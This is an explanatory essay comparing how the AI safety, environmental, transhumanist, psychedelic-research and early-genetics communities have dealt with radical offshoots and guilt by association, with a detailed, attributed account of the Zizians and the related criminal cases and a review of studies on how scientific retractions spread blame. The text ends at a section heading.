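# How scientific and advocacy communities manage radical offshoots and guilt by association

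## Radical offshoots, guilt by association and the five communities compared

Scientific fields and political movements sometimes have to answer for people they do not control. A few people who share a community's ideas, or who once came to its meetings, commit a crime or found a cult. Journalists, officials and rivals then judge the rest of the community by them, and its members must decide whether to expel someone, issue a statement, change the community's name or keep quiet. Environmentalists faced this problem when arsonists acted in the name of the earth, as did geneticists when the world turned against eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children.

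People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence now face guilt by association too. The Zizians, a cultlike group, came out of the *rationalist community*, the network around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, where much of the early concern about AI took shape. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) links the group to six deaths. *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) presents its members as sharing one mission, to thwart the rise of AI.

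Federal charges allege that a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in April 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). The fire hurt no one. Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look hard at what they had helped to incite. *Doomer* is a mostly hostile name for people who think AI may well cause human extinction, and it is often used loosely. Krishnan used it for a whole community of researchers and writers, while the headline on an Associated Press story by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, used it for the accused.

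Few such acts had occurred, and Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend of AI-related violence at that point. A Princeton group that tracks political violence had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres, but much of the anger at data centres is about power bills and noise rather than extinction. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was not appropriate to blame the AI safety community. Covarrubias added that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme action, and that preventing this should be an ongoing task.

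### The terms

A *parent community* is the scientific field or movement that a radical group came from, or that outsiders link it with. A *radical offshoot* is a group or person that came out of a parent community and went beyond its accepted beliefs or methods. Stop AI is an example. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI, a protest movement that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the group they then started was willing to break the law through civil disobedience.

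*Guilt by association* means judging people or claims by the conduct of others linked to them. Teachers of writing usually class it as a fallacy. Excelsior OWL's *Guilt by Association Fallacy* gives the example of two politicians who back the same bill for free school lunches, one of whom has a known history of corruption. Neither the corruption nor the shared support for the bill shows that the other politician is dishonest or that the bill is bad.

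In *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, Blanchard (2020) argued that when a suspect source shares one's belief, it is sometimes a mistake to dismiss this as unimportant. The agreement might be a sign that the belief is false, or that one reached it in the same faulty way. It might also suggest that the belief is connected to a vice, or that one has missed something about the stakes.

Piovarchy, in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, replied that such company rarely gives a reason for doubt. He distinguishes being unreliable from being reliably wrong. Someone who calls a fair coin correctly half the time is unreliable, and their guess carries no information about the next toss. Only someone who is wrong nearly every time would be worth betting against. People with bad values or wild theories are seldom wrong that systematically, because they mostly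 form their beliefs without much regard to the evidence for or against them. Even a consistently wrong guesser helps little when there are many possible answers. Learning that a die will not land on three, for example, raises the chance of each other face only from one in six to one in five. Piovarchy does allow that sharing a belief with bad company can count against it if there is separate evidence that a person forms beliefs in the same way as that company.

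The exception suggests that an outsider could fairly learn something about a network from the radical groups it produces, but not whether its beliefs are true. A cult's fear of AI is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since many people who never joined a cult fear it too. *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, by the journalist Max Read (2025), describes the rationalist community as a breeding ground for cults. If this is right, it is some evidence about how people in that community reason, recruit or live together.

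In practice people conflate the two judgements because they cannot check most arguments themselves. In *Wiser Together* (2025), Jarczewski uses the term *epistemic reputation* for the standing of a person, group or institution as a source of knowledge. He argues that people use it as second-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust a speaker. A legislator's aide with no training in machine learning, for example, has little else to judge by.

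Incitement is a separate charge. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Testing that causal claim would require knowing what the attackers read and how it affected them. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He also warned that outsiders easily conflate people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

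Disgrace can also spread through a personal tie, without any argument. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described *courtesy stigma*, the discredit that reaches people merely linked to a disgraced person, such as a hangman's family. One of his examples is a letter to a newspaper advice column from a twelve-year-old girl whose father had been in prison. Her classmates' mothers kept their daughters away from her to protect the daughters' reputations. Goffman thought that such trouble spreads outward and weakens with distance, and he noted that people avoid or end these ties as a result. A researcher who once shared a house or a web forum with a future offender is in roughly the girl's position, although the researcher, unlike a daughter, can cut the tie.

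Scientists have their own method of cutting ties, which the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named *boundary work* in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). They credit science with selected qualities to draw a public line between it and whatever they reject. One of Gieryn's cases is phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a skull reveal a person's character. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists accused the phrenologists of having religious ambitions, proposing theories too vague to test, and appealing to popular opinion instead of to experts. George Combe, a prominent local phrenologist, replied that he relied on experience like any other man of science and compared himself to Galileo, but the anatomists won.

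Gieryn found that scientists draw such lines to expand into other professions' domains, to shut out rivals as "pseudo" or "amateur", and to escape blame by putting the responsibility for harm on people outside the profession. The last use matters most after a scandal. Where they draw the line depends on their purpose. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, and as theoretical and pure when contrasting it with engineering. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, because science is all of those things and Tyndall picked the description that served him. Similarly, a movement's claim that an embarrassing person was never really one of its own may be true even if it is convenient.

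*Distancing* is any act by which a community separates itself from an offshoot. *Expulsion* removes a person or group from an organisation, or bars them by rule. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman about the founders of Stop AI, "I kicked them out." *Condemnation* is a public statement that rejects an act or a group. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for" (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). A community can also rename itself, or its members can stop attending meetings linked to the offshoot without announcing it.

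Whether managing radical offshoots is worth the effort depends partly on the *radical flank effect*, the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals. For example, the effect is positive if arson by a few radical environmentalists makes a legislator more willing to negotiate with moderate forest lobbyists, and negative if it makes the legislator refuse to meet any forest advocates.

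### The five communities

*AI risk research* is the study of how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, including human extinction, and how to prevent it. The broader *AI safety movement* includes the researchers, funders, policy groups and activists who work to reduce these risks. Much of its funding and many of its staff came from *effective altruism* (EA), a movement to do the most good with given resources. Yudkowsky is the most uncompromising of the well-known figures in AI safety. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, brought the cause to street protests. The Zizians embarrassed the AI safety movement most, and the attack on Altman's home renewed the same questions about guilt by association.

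In the United States, large environmental membership groups such as the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society lobbied Congress and went to court to protect wild land, wildlife, air and water. Dave Foreman had lobbied for the Wilderness Society before he and several friends founded Earth First! in 1980. Its members blockaded logging roads, and some drove spikes into trees to wreck saws. In the 1990s a more radical network, the Earth Liberation Front, grew out of Earth First! in Britain and spread to the United States, where its anonymous cells set fire to buildings.

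Transhumanists want to use technology to lengthen life and go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. In the 1990s the most visible were the Extropians, a largely Californian circle around the philosopher Max More and the magazine *Extropy*, who combined hopes of immortality with a strong distrust of government. Critics found them cultish. Two other philosophers, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to pursue those hopes in a more academic setting.

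Psychedelic researchers study drugs such as LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, often as treatments for mental illness. Psychiatrists spoke for the field in the 1950s, but its best-known figure later became Timothy Leary, a Harvard psychologist who came to promote the drugs to the general public. Researchers still have to turn enthusiasts away. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* describes the first year or so of a programme at the University of Toronto, when strangers flooded the staff with offers of money on unclear terms and of illegally made drugs to speed up the work. Many researchers have also taken psychedelics themselves, which makes it harder to separate scientists from enthusiasts. *Psychedelic researchers’ own experiences of psychedelic substances* notes that two researchers, Peter Hendricks and Charles Nichols, have called this "the elephant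 in the room".

After biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's pea experiments in 1900, early geneticists wanted to work out the laws of heredity. Charles Davenport, who directed a research station at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, was one of the field's leading American spokesmen. He also founded the Eugenics Record Office there in 1910, and later became an embarrassment to the science he had spoken for.

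The word "offshoot" fits genetics badly, because leading geneticists helped to found eugenics and it was not the work of a breakaway fringe. Leary was no outsider either, since he held his Harvard post when he began giving people psilocybin. Among the transhumanists, the Extropians came first, and the more respectable association branched off from their scene. The word also doesn't suit the man accused of attacking Altman's home. PauseAI says he joined its public chat server about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages there and had no other part in the group, which would mean he never belonged to it and so could not have split from it.

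### What limits a community's choices

Four features most affect which responses are open to a community. The entries below describe each community as it was when its radicals caused it trouble.

| Community | Formal membership | Control over jobs and journals | A body that can speak for all | How the radicals differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | In some groups; many forums are open to anyone | Partial: funders and employers can refuse people, but anyone can publish online | None | Stop AI in methods; the Zizians in aims and methods |
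| Environmentalism | In the large national groups; radical cells kept no lists | Very little | None, though the large groups carried weight | Mostly in methods |
| Transhumanism | In small associations | Very little | None before 1998 | In politics and manner |
| Psychedelic research | None that mattered | Strong: universities held the posts, and officials the drug permits | None | In aims and methods |
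| Early genetics | In scientific societies | Strong | The societies, if their members agreed | Hardly at all at first |

A group cannot expel someone who never joined it. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid being associated with extreme views, but the accused man had used a public server and never held an official role. An open forum can still set rules. Stop AI's leaders say that he also came to their forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and went quiet. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it did not stop whatever he did several months later, and it may have meant that nobody there heard about it beforehand.

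Control over jobs and platforms works even on people who refuse to leave a community. Edinburgh's anatomists could not stop Combe from believing in phrenology or attracting a popular audience. But Gieryn recounts that the university did not give him its chair of logic, and that the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely debated their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a section. Scientists later took some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology without admitting Combe himself. An environmental group has no such control over an arsonist, who needs neither a professorship nor a journal. AI safety lies somewhere between the two, because a grant-maker can reject an applicant, but people can still read the applicant's essays.

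Outsiders are less likely to notice a condemnation when a movement has no central body to issue it. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are separate organisations with similar names, and a statement from one commits only its own members. Elmore expects this to matter less as the public learns more about AI, and told Goldman that it will not be so easy to paint everyone "with one brush". This depends on outsiders telling the groups apart, and people who gain from the confusion have no reason to do so.

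How easily moderates can distance themselves from radicals also depends on what the two groups disagree about. When they share an aim and differ only over methods, as PauseAI and Stop AI do, the moderates can reject the radicals' methods without weakening their own case, though a hostile listener will notice the shared aim first. When the aims differ as well, the moderates can more easily say that they want something else, but they then have to explain why the radicals found so much to use in the community's ideas. The geneticists had the hardest position because many of them had shared both the aims and the methods of eugenics, and had to change their own minds before they could distance themselves from it.

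## How the Zizians grew out of the rationalist community

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to find a job and help make AI safe. Her lawyers have said in court filings that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Unlike the man accused of attacking Altman's home, LaSota was well known at the rationalist community's main institutions before she turned on them.

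### From workshops to a private doctrine

Two organisations drew her in. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on forming accurate beliefs, handling disagreements and getting things done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, works on the safety of AI smarter than people.

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan traced many newcomers' high hopes to the Sequences, the essays by Yudkowsky that brought the community together. The essays implicitly promise an art of thinking that will make readers successful and give them a part in deciding humanity's future. According to Brennan, newcomers instead found ordinary people with no techniques beyond those taught in a first statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

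LaSota's disappointment was more personal. A senior figure at CFAR told her that she was probably "net negative", meaning that she would do more harm than good to the effort to do something about AI. Read recounts that by 2019 she had lost faith in both institutions. She also wrote that she had come to believe a former employee's accusation that people at MIRI had had sex with minors and that the institute had spent donors' money to hide it. The accusation, which Read does not endorse, gave LaSota a moral case against the people who had turned her away, where before the quarrel had been about her own usefulness.

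She spread her views mainly through a blog. Brennan found that most members of dysfunctional rationalist groups, a term she prefers to "cultish", were in a precarious position when they joined. Many were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were especially likely to join, because families often cut them off and a small group can feel like a refuge. Someone with nowhere else to live is also less able to object or leave. Several people told Brennan that the main sign someone had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months, and so lost touch with friends who might have challenged their new beliefs.

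LaSota taught these recruits that every creature with even the potential for sentience is a person, so in her view eating meat was a form of mass murder. She also taught that the two hemispheres of a brain are separate people, each with its own gender and moral character. She estimated that one person in 20 has a single good hemisphere and one in 400 has two. The second figure is the first squared, so it appears to be calculated rather than observed. She considered everyone else "nongood", a puppet of an evil society, which gave members who believed her a reason to dismiss nearly any critic in advance.

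In 2018 LaSota and some friends tried to put one half of the brain to sleep at a time, as dolphins do, to give each half a separate awareness. One of them, Maia Pasek, reportedly died by suicide during the experiments. Brennan thinks such practices probably made members less able to reason.

Brennan puts more weight on the group's use of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Rationalists had long discussed how to deal with threats, and the Zizians concluded that one should always escalate when threatened. A simple model gives this reasoning some support. Suppose a blackmailer gains *g* if the target gives in and loses *c* if the target fights. If the target gives in with probability *p*, the blackmailer gains on average only when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If everyone knows that the target never gives in, *p* is zero and the blackmailer can expect to lose by making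 any threat.

The argument depends on the other side knowing about the policy and caring about the consequences. A landlord with an eviction order or an officer at a traffic stop expects an ordinary tenant or driver and acts accordingly. The policy then deters nobody and only commits the person who follows it to a fight, often one they cannot win.

In November 2019 LaSota and three associates, wearing Guy Fawkes masks, barricaded the entrance to a CFAR reunion and refused to let the participants leave. Police sent a SWAT team and arrested all four. In a pamphlet, the group attacked MIRI's work on aligning AI with human values and asked, "What is alignment but morality?" Read found from the group's blog posts that the police tactics radicalised them further. They later sued Sonoma County, alleging civil rights violations.

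LaSota and another of the four, Gwen Danielson, then skipped bail. According to Courthouse News, LaSota disappeared in August 2022, when she faked her own death. By then she was a fugitive as well as an outcast, with few ways back to a normal life.

### Six deaths and the court cases

Three of LaSota's associates, Suri Dao, Alexander "Somni" Leatham and Emma Borhanian, were living in converted box trucks on a lot in Vallejo, California. According to prosecutors, whose account Courthouse News reported, Dao asked the landlord, Curtis Lind, to help with a leak in November 2022, two days before the sheriff's office was due to evict the three. Someone hit Lind on the head as he bent down. He woke with a fractured skull and a samurai sword through his torso, and the three tenants were standing over him with knives. He drew a gun, killed Borhanian and wounded Leatham.

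On New Year's Eve that year, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. It was the thirtieth birthday of their daughter Michelle, a friend of LaSota's, who had been estranged from her parents for about a year. Hours earlier, Rita had texted her to apologise for the rift. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!"

The group was then mostly quiet for two years. On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death in Vallejo before he could testify about the attack on him. Three days later in Vermont a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and a German software developer whom officials call Felix Bauckholt and friends knew as Ophelia. Police had been watching the pair since a hotel employee reported their tactical clothing and a visible gun. Maland and Bauckholt died in the shootout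 that followed. In February police in Maryland arrested LaSota and two associates, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, after a landowner complained about box trucks on his property.

The six deaths usually linked to the Zizians include those of two members, Borhanian and Bauckholt, so the figure does not mean that the group killed six people. As of the latest report on each case, prosecutors had not won a conviction for any of the killings.

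The main sources for the Vermont and Vallejo cases are Keays's *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'* (2026), local reporting by Hopkins, and Courthouse News.

| Defendant | Accusation | Last reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind in 2022, and murder of Borhanian, although Lind fired the shot | December 2025: judge paused the case against Dao over mental competence and might try the two separately | Courthouse News |
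| Snyder (Maximilian) | Murder of Lind, allegedly to stop him testifying | Pleaded not guilty in March 2025; awaiting trial | Hopkins |
| Youngblut | Murder of Maland, with a possible death sentence | Pleaded not guilty; in September 2026 the judge set the next hearing for 23 November | Keays |
| Zajko | Murder of her parents; supplying the gun used to kill Maland; trespass, gun and drug offences in Maryland | Charged with the murders in June 2026; denies involvement | ABC News |
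| LaSota | Federal charge of gun possession by a fugitive; trespass, gun and drug offences in Maryland; no charge over any death | November 2026: will represent herself in the federal case | Fenton |
| Blank | Trespass, gun and drug offences in Maryland | Charges pending in June 2026 | ABC News |

Some of these cases look far from certain. The Pennsylvania district attorney said that if Zajko did not pull the trigger, she was "certainly aligned with those who did", but he conceded that there was no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*). Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

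Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the Vermont stop. They say agents were trying to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" despite knowing that Bauckholt had a valid visa, according to *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (Elder-Connors, 2026). The Independent found that disputes over vegan diets, the defendants' mental competence and their identities had slowed the Vallejo case. At one point, Dao claimed to be "Joshua of Nazareth".

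### How reporters explained the violence

After the Vermont shooting, the New York Post wrote of a "migrant suspect", and right-wing accounts spread claims that the killer was an illegal immigrant. Both people in the car were in the country legally. The first news stories had nothing to do with AI, but coverage soon turned to the rationalists.

Later coverage differed widely in the prominence it gave AI. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News lists AI last among the group's radical beliefs, after veganism, animal rights and gender identity. *Zizians* (Kay, 2026) is a November review in Quillette of a book by Andy Ngo. Quillette's summary credits the book with showing how LaSota turned "AI doom" and Roko's Basilisk into a cult tied to eight deaths. Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help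 to create it. The summary does not explain its figure of eight, but adding the suicides of Pasek and another associate, Jay Winterford, to the usual count of six deaths would give that total.

The dead were a landlord, a retirement-age couple, a border agent and two members of the group. None of them worked for an AI company or on AI policy, which counts against the picture of a campaign to stop AI. Reporters did have grounds for connecting the group to AI, since LaSota came to the Bay Area because of AI and first protested against people who worked on it. Some coverage also treated guilt as settled before trial. Courthouse News wrote that Snyder had killed Lind in the same sentence that noted he was awaiting trial.

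### Which warnings worked

The community first responded privately. Someone at CFAR told LaSota that she would probably do harm, and organisers of rationalist events began to keep her and her associates out. After the 2019 blockade, about three years before the first killing, members put up a public website, zizians.info, that named her and warned people to stay away from her.

After the deaths in Vallejo and Pennsylvania, LessWrong users circulated a second public warning in February 2023. This "community alert" was by a writer called SefaShapiro, who had pieced together the group's movements. According to Read, who draws on the alert, police in Vallejo reportedly met LaSota at the scene of the attack on Lind and knew there was a warrant for her arrest, but did not detain her because she said she needed a hospital. A few weeks later police in Pennsylvania arrested her for obstructing the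 investigation into the Zajkos' deaths, and the authorities released her in mid-2023.

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who had known people in the group, recognised Bauckholt's name soon after the Vermont shooting. She wrote on Twitter that Bauckholt had been involved in rationalist discussions and was "somewhat of a Ziz fan". So at least one person in the community had known of Bauckholt's interest, but admiring a blogger would not normally be a reason to contact the police.

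The warnings probably worked best for people still in contact with other rationalists, because they could read the warnings and ask around. Nobody can know how many people stayed away because of them. The warnings did not reach everyone, since Youngblut, Bauckholt and Snyder are all linked to killings more than five years after the website went up. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog, and someone who reads a blog alone may never hear what a community says about its author. The warnings also could not do what the police could have done in Vallejo.

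Exclusion may also have done harm. Brennan advises people to stay in touch with friends whose group is going wrong, and not to attack them or make them defend the group. Brennan saw other rationalists at parties make the staff of Leverage Research, another troubled organisation, justify their employer. The staff stopped going, and so had fewer outside friends when they most needed them. Keeping in touch would have been harder with the Zizians, who tended to cut off their old friends. Organisers also could not reasonably have been expected to keep inviting the people behind a blockade that had trapped others in a building.

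Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's friend. They gave answers that a community often hostile to outsiders might not have given a reporter. But many of the ten interviewees are anonymous, and Brennan left several small groups unidentified for privacy, saying that they seemed to have done no harm beyond "bad takes". The Zizians have no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any account of their inner life speculative.

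### Why cultish groups formed around rationalism

Leverage Research is the most useful comparison, because it had similar surroundings but no killings. It was an independent organisation split into many small research groups. Its staff developed "Connection Theory", which was meant to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew diagrams of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with their partner could conclude through this practice that they did not love them, and the relationship could end.

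When the theory proved incomplete, the researchers turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons". The word was a metaphor at first, but many began to take the occult seriously. Zoe Curzi, who had worked at Leverage, described in 2021 how her subgroup held sessions of two to six hours to identify a demon from a rival group and remove it. Eventually Leverage broke into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

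No single leader designed this. Some research groups stayed normal, while in others nearly everyone was both hurting people and being hurt. Brennan found that groups with a practical goal, such as one that incubated a cryptocurrency, fared much better than those that spent ten hours at a time examining each other's minds. CFAR also taught psychological techniques, but it mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped techniques that did not seem to help. Brennan concludes that long, tense conversations about a group's own feelings are dangerous, and that work that can visibly succeed or fail keeps people's beliefs in check.

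The differences between groups within Leverage are good evidence for this, since the groups shared an employer, a social circle and most of their ideas. They are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because part of the difference may have come from who was in each group rather than what they did there. Leverage disliked firing people and moved those who were struggling from group to group, and steadier researchers may have preferred the practical projects.

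Isolation was the other common factor. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, while their employer arranged their meals, transport and even post. Leverage's research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups could not correct the others. The Zizians were isolated too, but they also believed that one must always respond to a threat by escalating, and they faced arrest warrants and an eviction. With only two communities to compare, nobody can say how much of the violence came from that belief and how much from the legal pressure.

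Brennan's most disputable claim is that beliefs were the main problem. Many academics who study abusive groups treat doctrine as an excuse for control that works through threats, sleep deprivation and isolation. Brennan's interviewees mostly disagreed, and Brennan cites Snyder as someone who allegedly killed even though nobody had had a chance to coerce him. But Read notes that Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence two months before the killings. Snyder was therefore close to at least one other person connected to the group, and a blog may not have been his only influence.

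In Brennan's account, people who think AI may soon wipe out humanity, but who lack the skills to do anything about it, will be tempted to join any project that seems to offer them a role. Believing that the stakes are this high can also make almost any harm seem justified. One interviewee familiar with the Zizians thought it had distorted their sense of proportion, so that a gunfight with police felt no bigger than an argument over the dishes. Brennan advises rationalists to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, to stop treating people without one as failures, and to teach that some acts, such as murder, are off limits however good the argument for them seems. Brennan does not ask rationalists to give up their concern about AI.

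Yudkowsky has instead pointed to the community's tolerance. He has said that early rationalists thought it important to put up with odd people, and that many such people found a home there, including a few who were seriously unwell and had a bad influence on others. This fits Brennan's picture of who joined, but it does not explain why some vulnerable recruits flourished. How they fared seems to have depended a good deal on the house they ended up in. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed completely in the cause. He recovered and learned to program there, and now works as a programmer and gives to AI safety charities.

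Read puts more of the blame on rationalist ideas and the temperament they reward. He argues that the community attracts people who feel inadequate, want friends and self-improvement, and will follow an argument wherever it leads. Such people find it hard to say "that sounds nuts" without a point-by-point rebuttal, and Read thinks that being able to dismiss an idea this way protects people from cults. Brennan similarly argues that two rationalist virtues, acting on one's conclusions and being willing to break rules, are risky together when the conclusion is wrong, but also credits them with the community's early and correct alarm about Covid-19.

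Both versions face the same difficulty: very few of the many people who have read the Sequences have joined anything like the Zizians. At most the ideas increase a small risk, perhaps mainly for people who are already isolated. Rationalists have disagreed about where the blame lies. When Taylor wrote in 2021 about psychotic breaks among people around MIRI and CFAR, the blogger Scott Alexander instead blamed a circle around a former head of MIRI, to which she had belonged. Taylor disputed his account. Whoever was right, Alexander's reply was boundary work, because it shifted the blame from the institutions to a faction at their edge.

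A different reply is that the Bay Area produced cults long before LessWrong. Read lists the Manson Family, Scientology, the self-improvement seminars known as est, and the Symbionese Liberation Army among rationalism's Californian forerunners. He means this as a criticism of rationalism, which he places in the same tradition. But the list can also support a defence. If the region attracts seekers and gives them unstable housing, some will form strange groups whatever they read. One of Brennan's interviewees went further and suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder are common enough elsewhere, but an odd philosophical motive makes them more interesting to read about.

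Counting dysfunctional groups could test that suggestion, but Brennan did not attempt it. Researchers would need to define a dysfunctional group before they started looking, and estimate the size of the rationalist community, which has no membership list. They would need the same count and estimate for a comparison population of similar age, income, mental health and housing, ideally in the same cities. Other Bay Area scenes built around self-improvement would be a better match than the general public. Researchers would also have to search equally hard in both populations. Rationalists write at length about their own failures, and Read assembled much of his story from their posts, but a meditation group that fell apart just as badly might leave no record.

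## How blame spreads from offenders to colleagues and fields

It would be hard to measure how much the Zizians have harmed other rationalists, because a lost invitation or a rejected job application leaves no public record. Scientific fraud is easier to study because scientists cite the papers they rely on, so citation databases show whose work they still use. A *retraction*, the formal withdrawal of a published paper, also has a date, which shows when everyone could learn that something was wrong. Economists have used these records to study how blame spreads from offenders to people who did nothing wrong.

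### From a retracted paper to its field

In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) began with 1,104 biomedical papers published by 2007 and retracted by 2009. They found the papers closest in subject to each one with the matching tool in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research. The tool compares keywords assigned by professional indexers, so scientists could not choose keywords to distance their own papers from a scandal. The economists kept only related papers that came out before the retraction and shared no author with the retracted paper. Their controls were the articles printed just before and after each related paper in the same journal issue.

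They then compared how yearly citations changed in the two groups after the retraction. An old paper's text doesn't change, so if its citations fall faster than those of the article printed next to it, scientists must be treating it differently.

The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations and their neighbours lost 5.7%. Each neighbour's loss was small, but a typical retracted paper had about 60 neighbours, so the average affected field lost about 75 citations in all, roughly equivalent to losing one of its most cited papers. The gap grew over the following years and showed no sign of closing.

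How much neighbours lost depended heavily on the reason for the retraction. They lost nothing when the findings were still sound, for example when a publisher had printed an article twice by mistake. When the findings were no longer reliable, neighbours lost 7.8% if the cause was deliberate deception and nothing on average if it was an honest mistake.

The affected fields also had an estimated 27% fewer new papers than control fields and about 74% less funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research. The funding figure counts only grants that led to a paper in the field within three years, so it partly double-counts the drop in papers.

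### From an offender to former collaborators

Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association*, looked at people instead of topics. They used 36 cases from 1993 to 2008 in which misconduct was found by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees fraud investigations in federally funded medical research. They traced 856 scientists who had published with an offender in the previous five years but had no part in the papers at issue, and excluded anything each had written with the offender. The controls were 1,149 scientists who had worked with someone funded by a similar grant.

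After the official finding, the offenders' former collaborators received 8 to 9% fewer citations per paper than the controls, though they published as many papers as before. The gap opened a year before the finding, which Hussinger and Pellens attribute to rumours during the investigation.

This result is less secure than the one for neighbouring papers. It rests mostly on comparing papers the collaborators wrote before the scandal with papers they wrote after it, and the later ones may have been weaker for some other reason. When Hussinger and Pellens instead counted the citations that arrived each year, they found little or no drop in three of their four models and a 9% drop in the fourth, which compares each scientist with his or her own past. They also describe their estimates as upper limits, because scientists with NIH grants are more prominent than most.

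None of the collaborators could have known that a colleague would later be found guilty. Hussinger and Pellens compare them to Hollywood actors during the Red Scare, who were less likely to get film roles if they had worked with someone who was later blacklisted. Sociologists call this *stigma by mere association*, a form of Goffman's courtesy stigma in which the tie was harmless when the person formed it.

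Hussinger and Pellens worry that such losses discourage whistleblowers, since a scientist who exposes a colleague may suffer for having worked with them. A member of a political movement who knows a would-be arsonist has a similar reason to keep quiet.

People who report their own errors seem to fare better. *The Retraction Penalty* found that authors who reported the problem themselves lost no citations to their earlier work, and may even have gained some. Clancy writes in *Does Science Self-Correct?* that authors report the problem themselves in about 22% of retractions, and that they lose about 10% of citations to their other work when someone else finds it. Part of the difference may be that people mostly report errors that are easy to forgive.

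### Who bears the blame

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) followed 376 faculty members at American medical schools who each had a paper retracted, with 759 similar scientists as controls. It looked only at their earlier papers on other subjects, to separate damage to the person from damage to the field. Citations to those papers fell by about 10% overall, by 17.6% when the retraction involved misconduct and by 8.2% when it came from a mistake.

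Famous scientists lost much more over misconduct than over mistakes. They also seem to have lost more than less famous scientists did over misconduct, though the evidence for that is weaker. Few of them were known to be the culprit. Public documents clearly blamed a particular person in only 24 of the 376 cases, and the people blamed for retracted papers were more often students, junior researchers or technicians, whom the study left out. Much of this penalty was therefore also guilt by association, although the head of a laboratory bears some responsibility for what it publishes.

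Hussinger and Pellens found that among former collaborators who had nothing to do with the fraud, the least-cited quarter lost 34% of their citations, the next quarter 20% and the next 11%, while the most-cited quarter had no clear loss. Junior researchers also fare worse when their own names are on the retracted paper. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger cite work by Jin and colleagues, who compared coauthors on the same retracted paper and found that the senior ones mostly escaped harm while some junior careers ended abruptly. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, likewise found that researchers with retracted papers often leave scientific publishing, especially those with less experience.

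These results are consistent with each other if readers judge a person by whatever else they know about them. Readers can judge a famous scientist who once worked with a fraudster by a long record, but they may know little about a new researcher except that collaboration. If movements work the same way, an association with extremists should hurt a new advocacy group more than an old one.

### Fear of taint or doubt about the science

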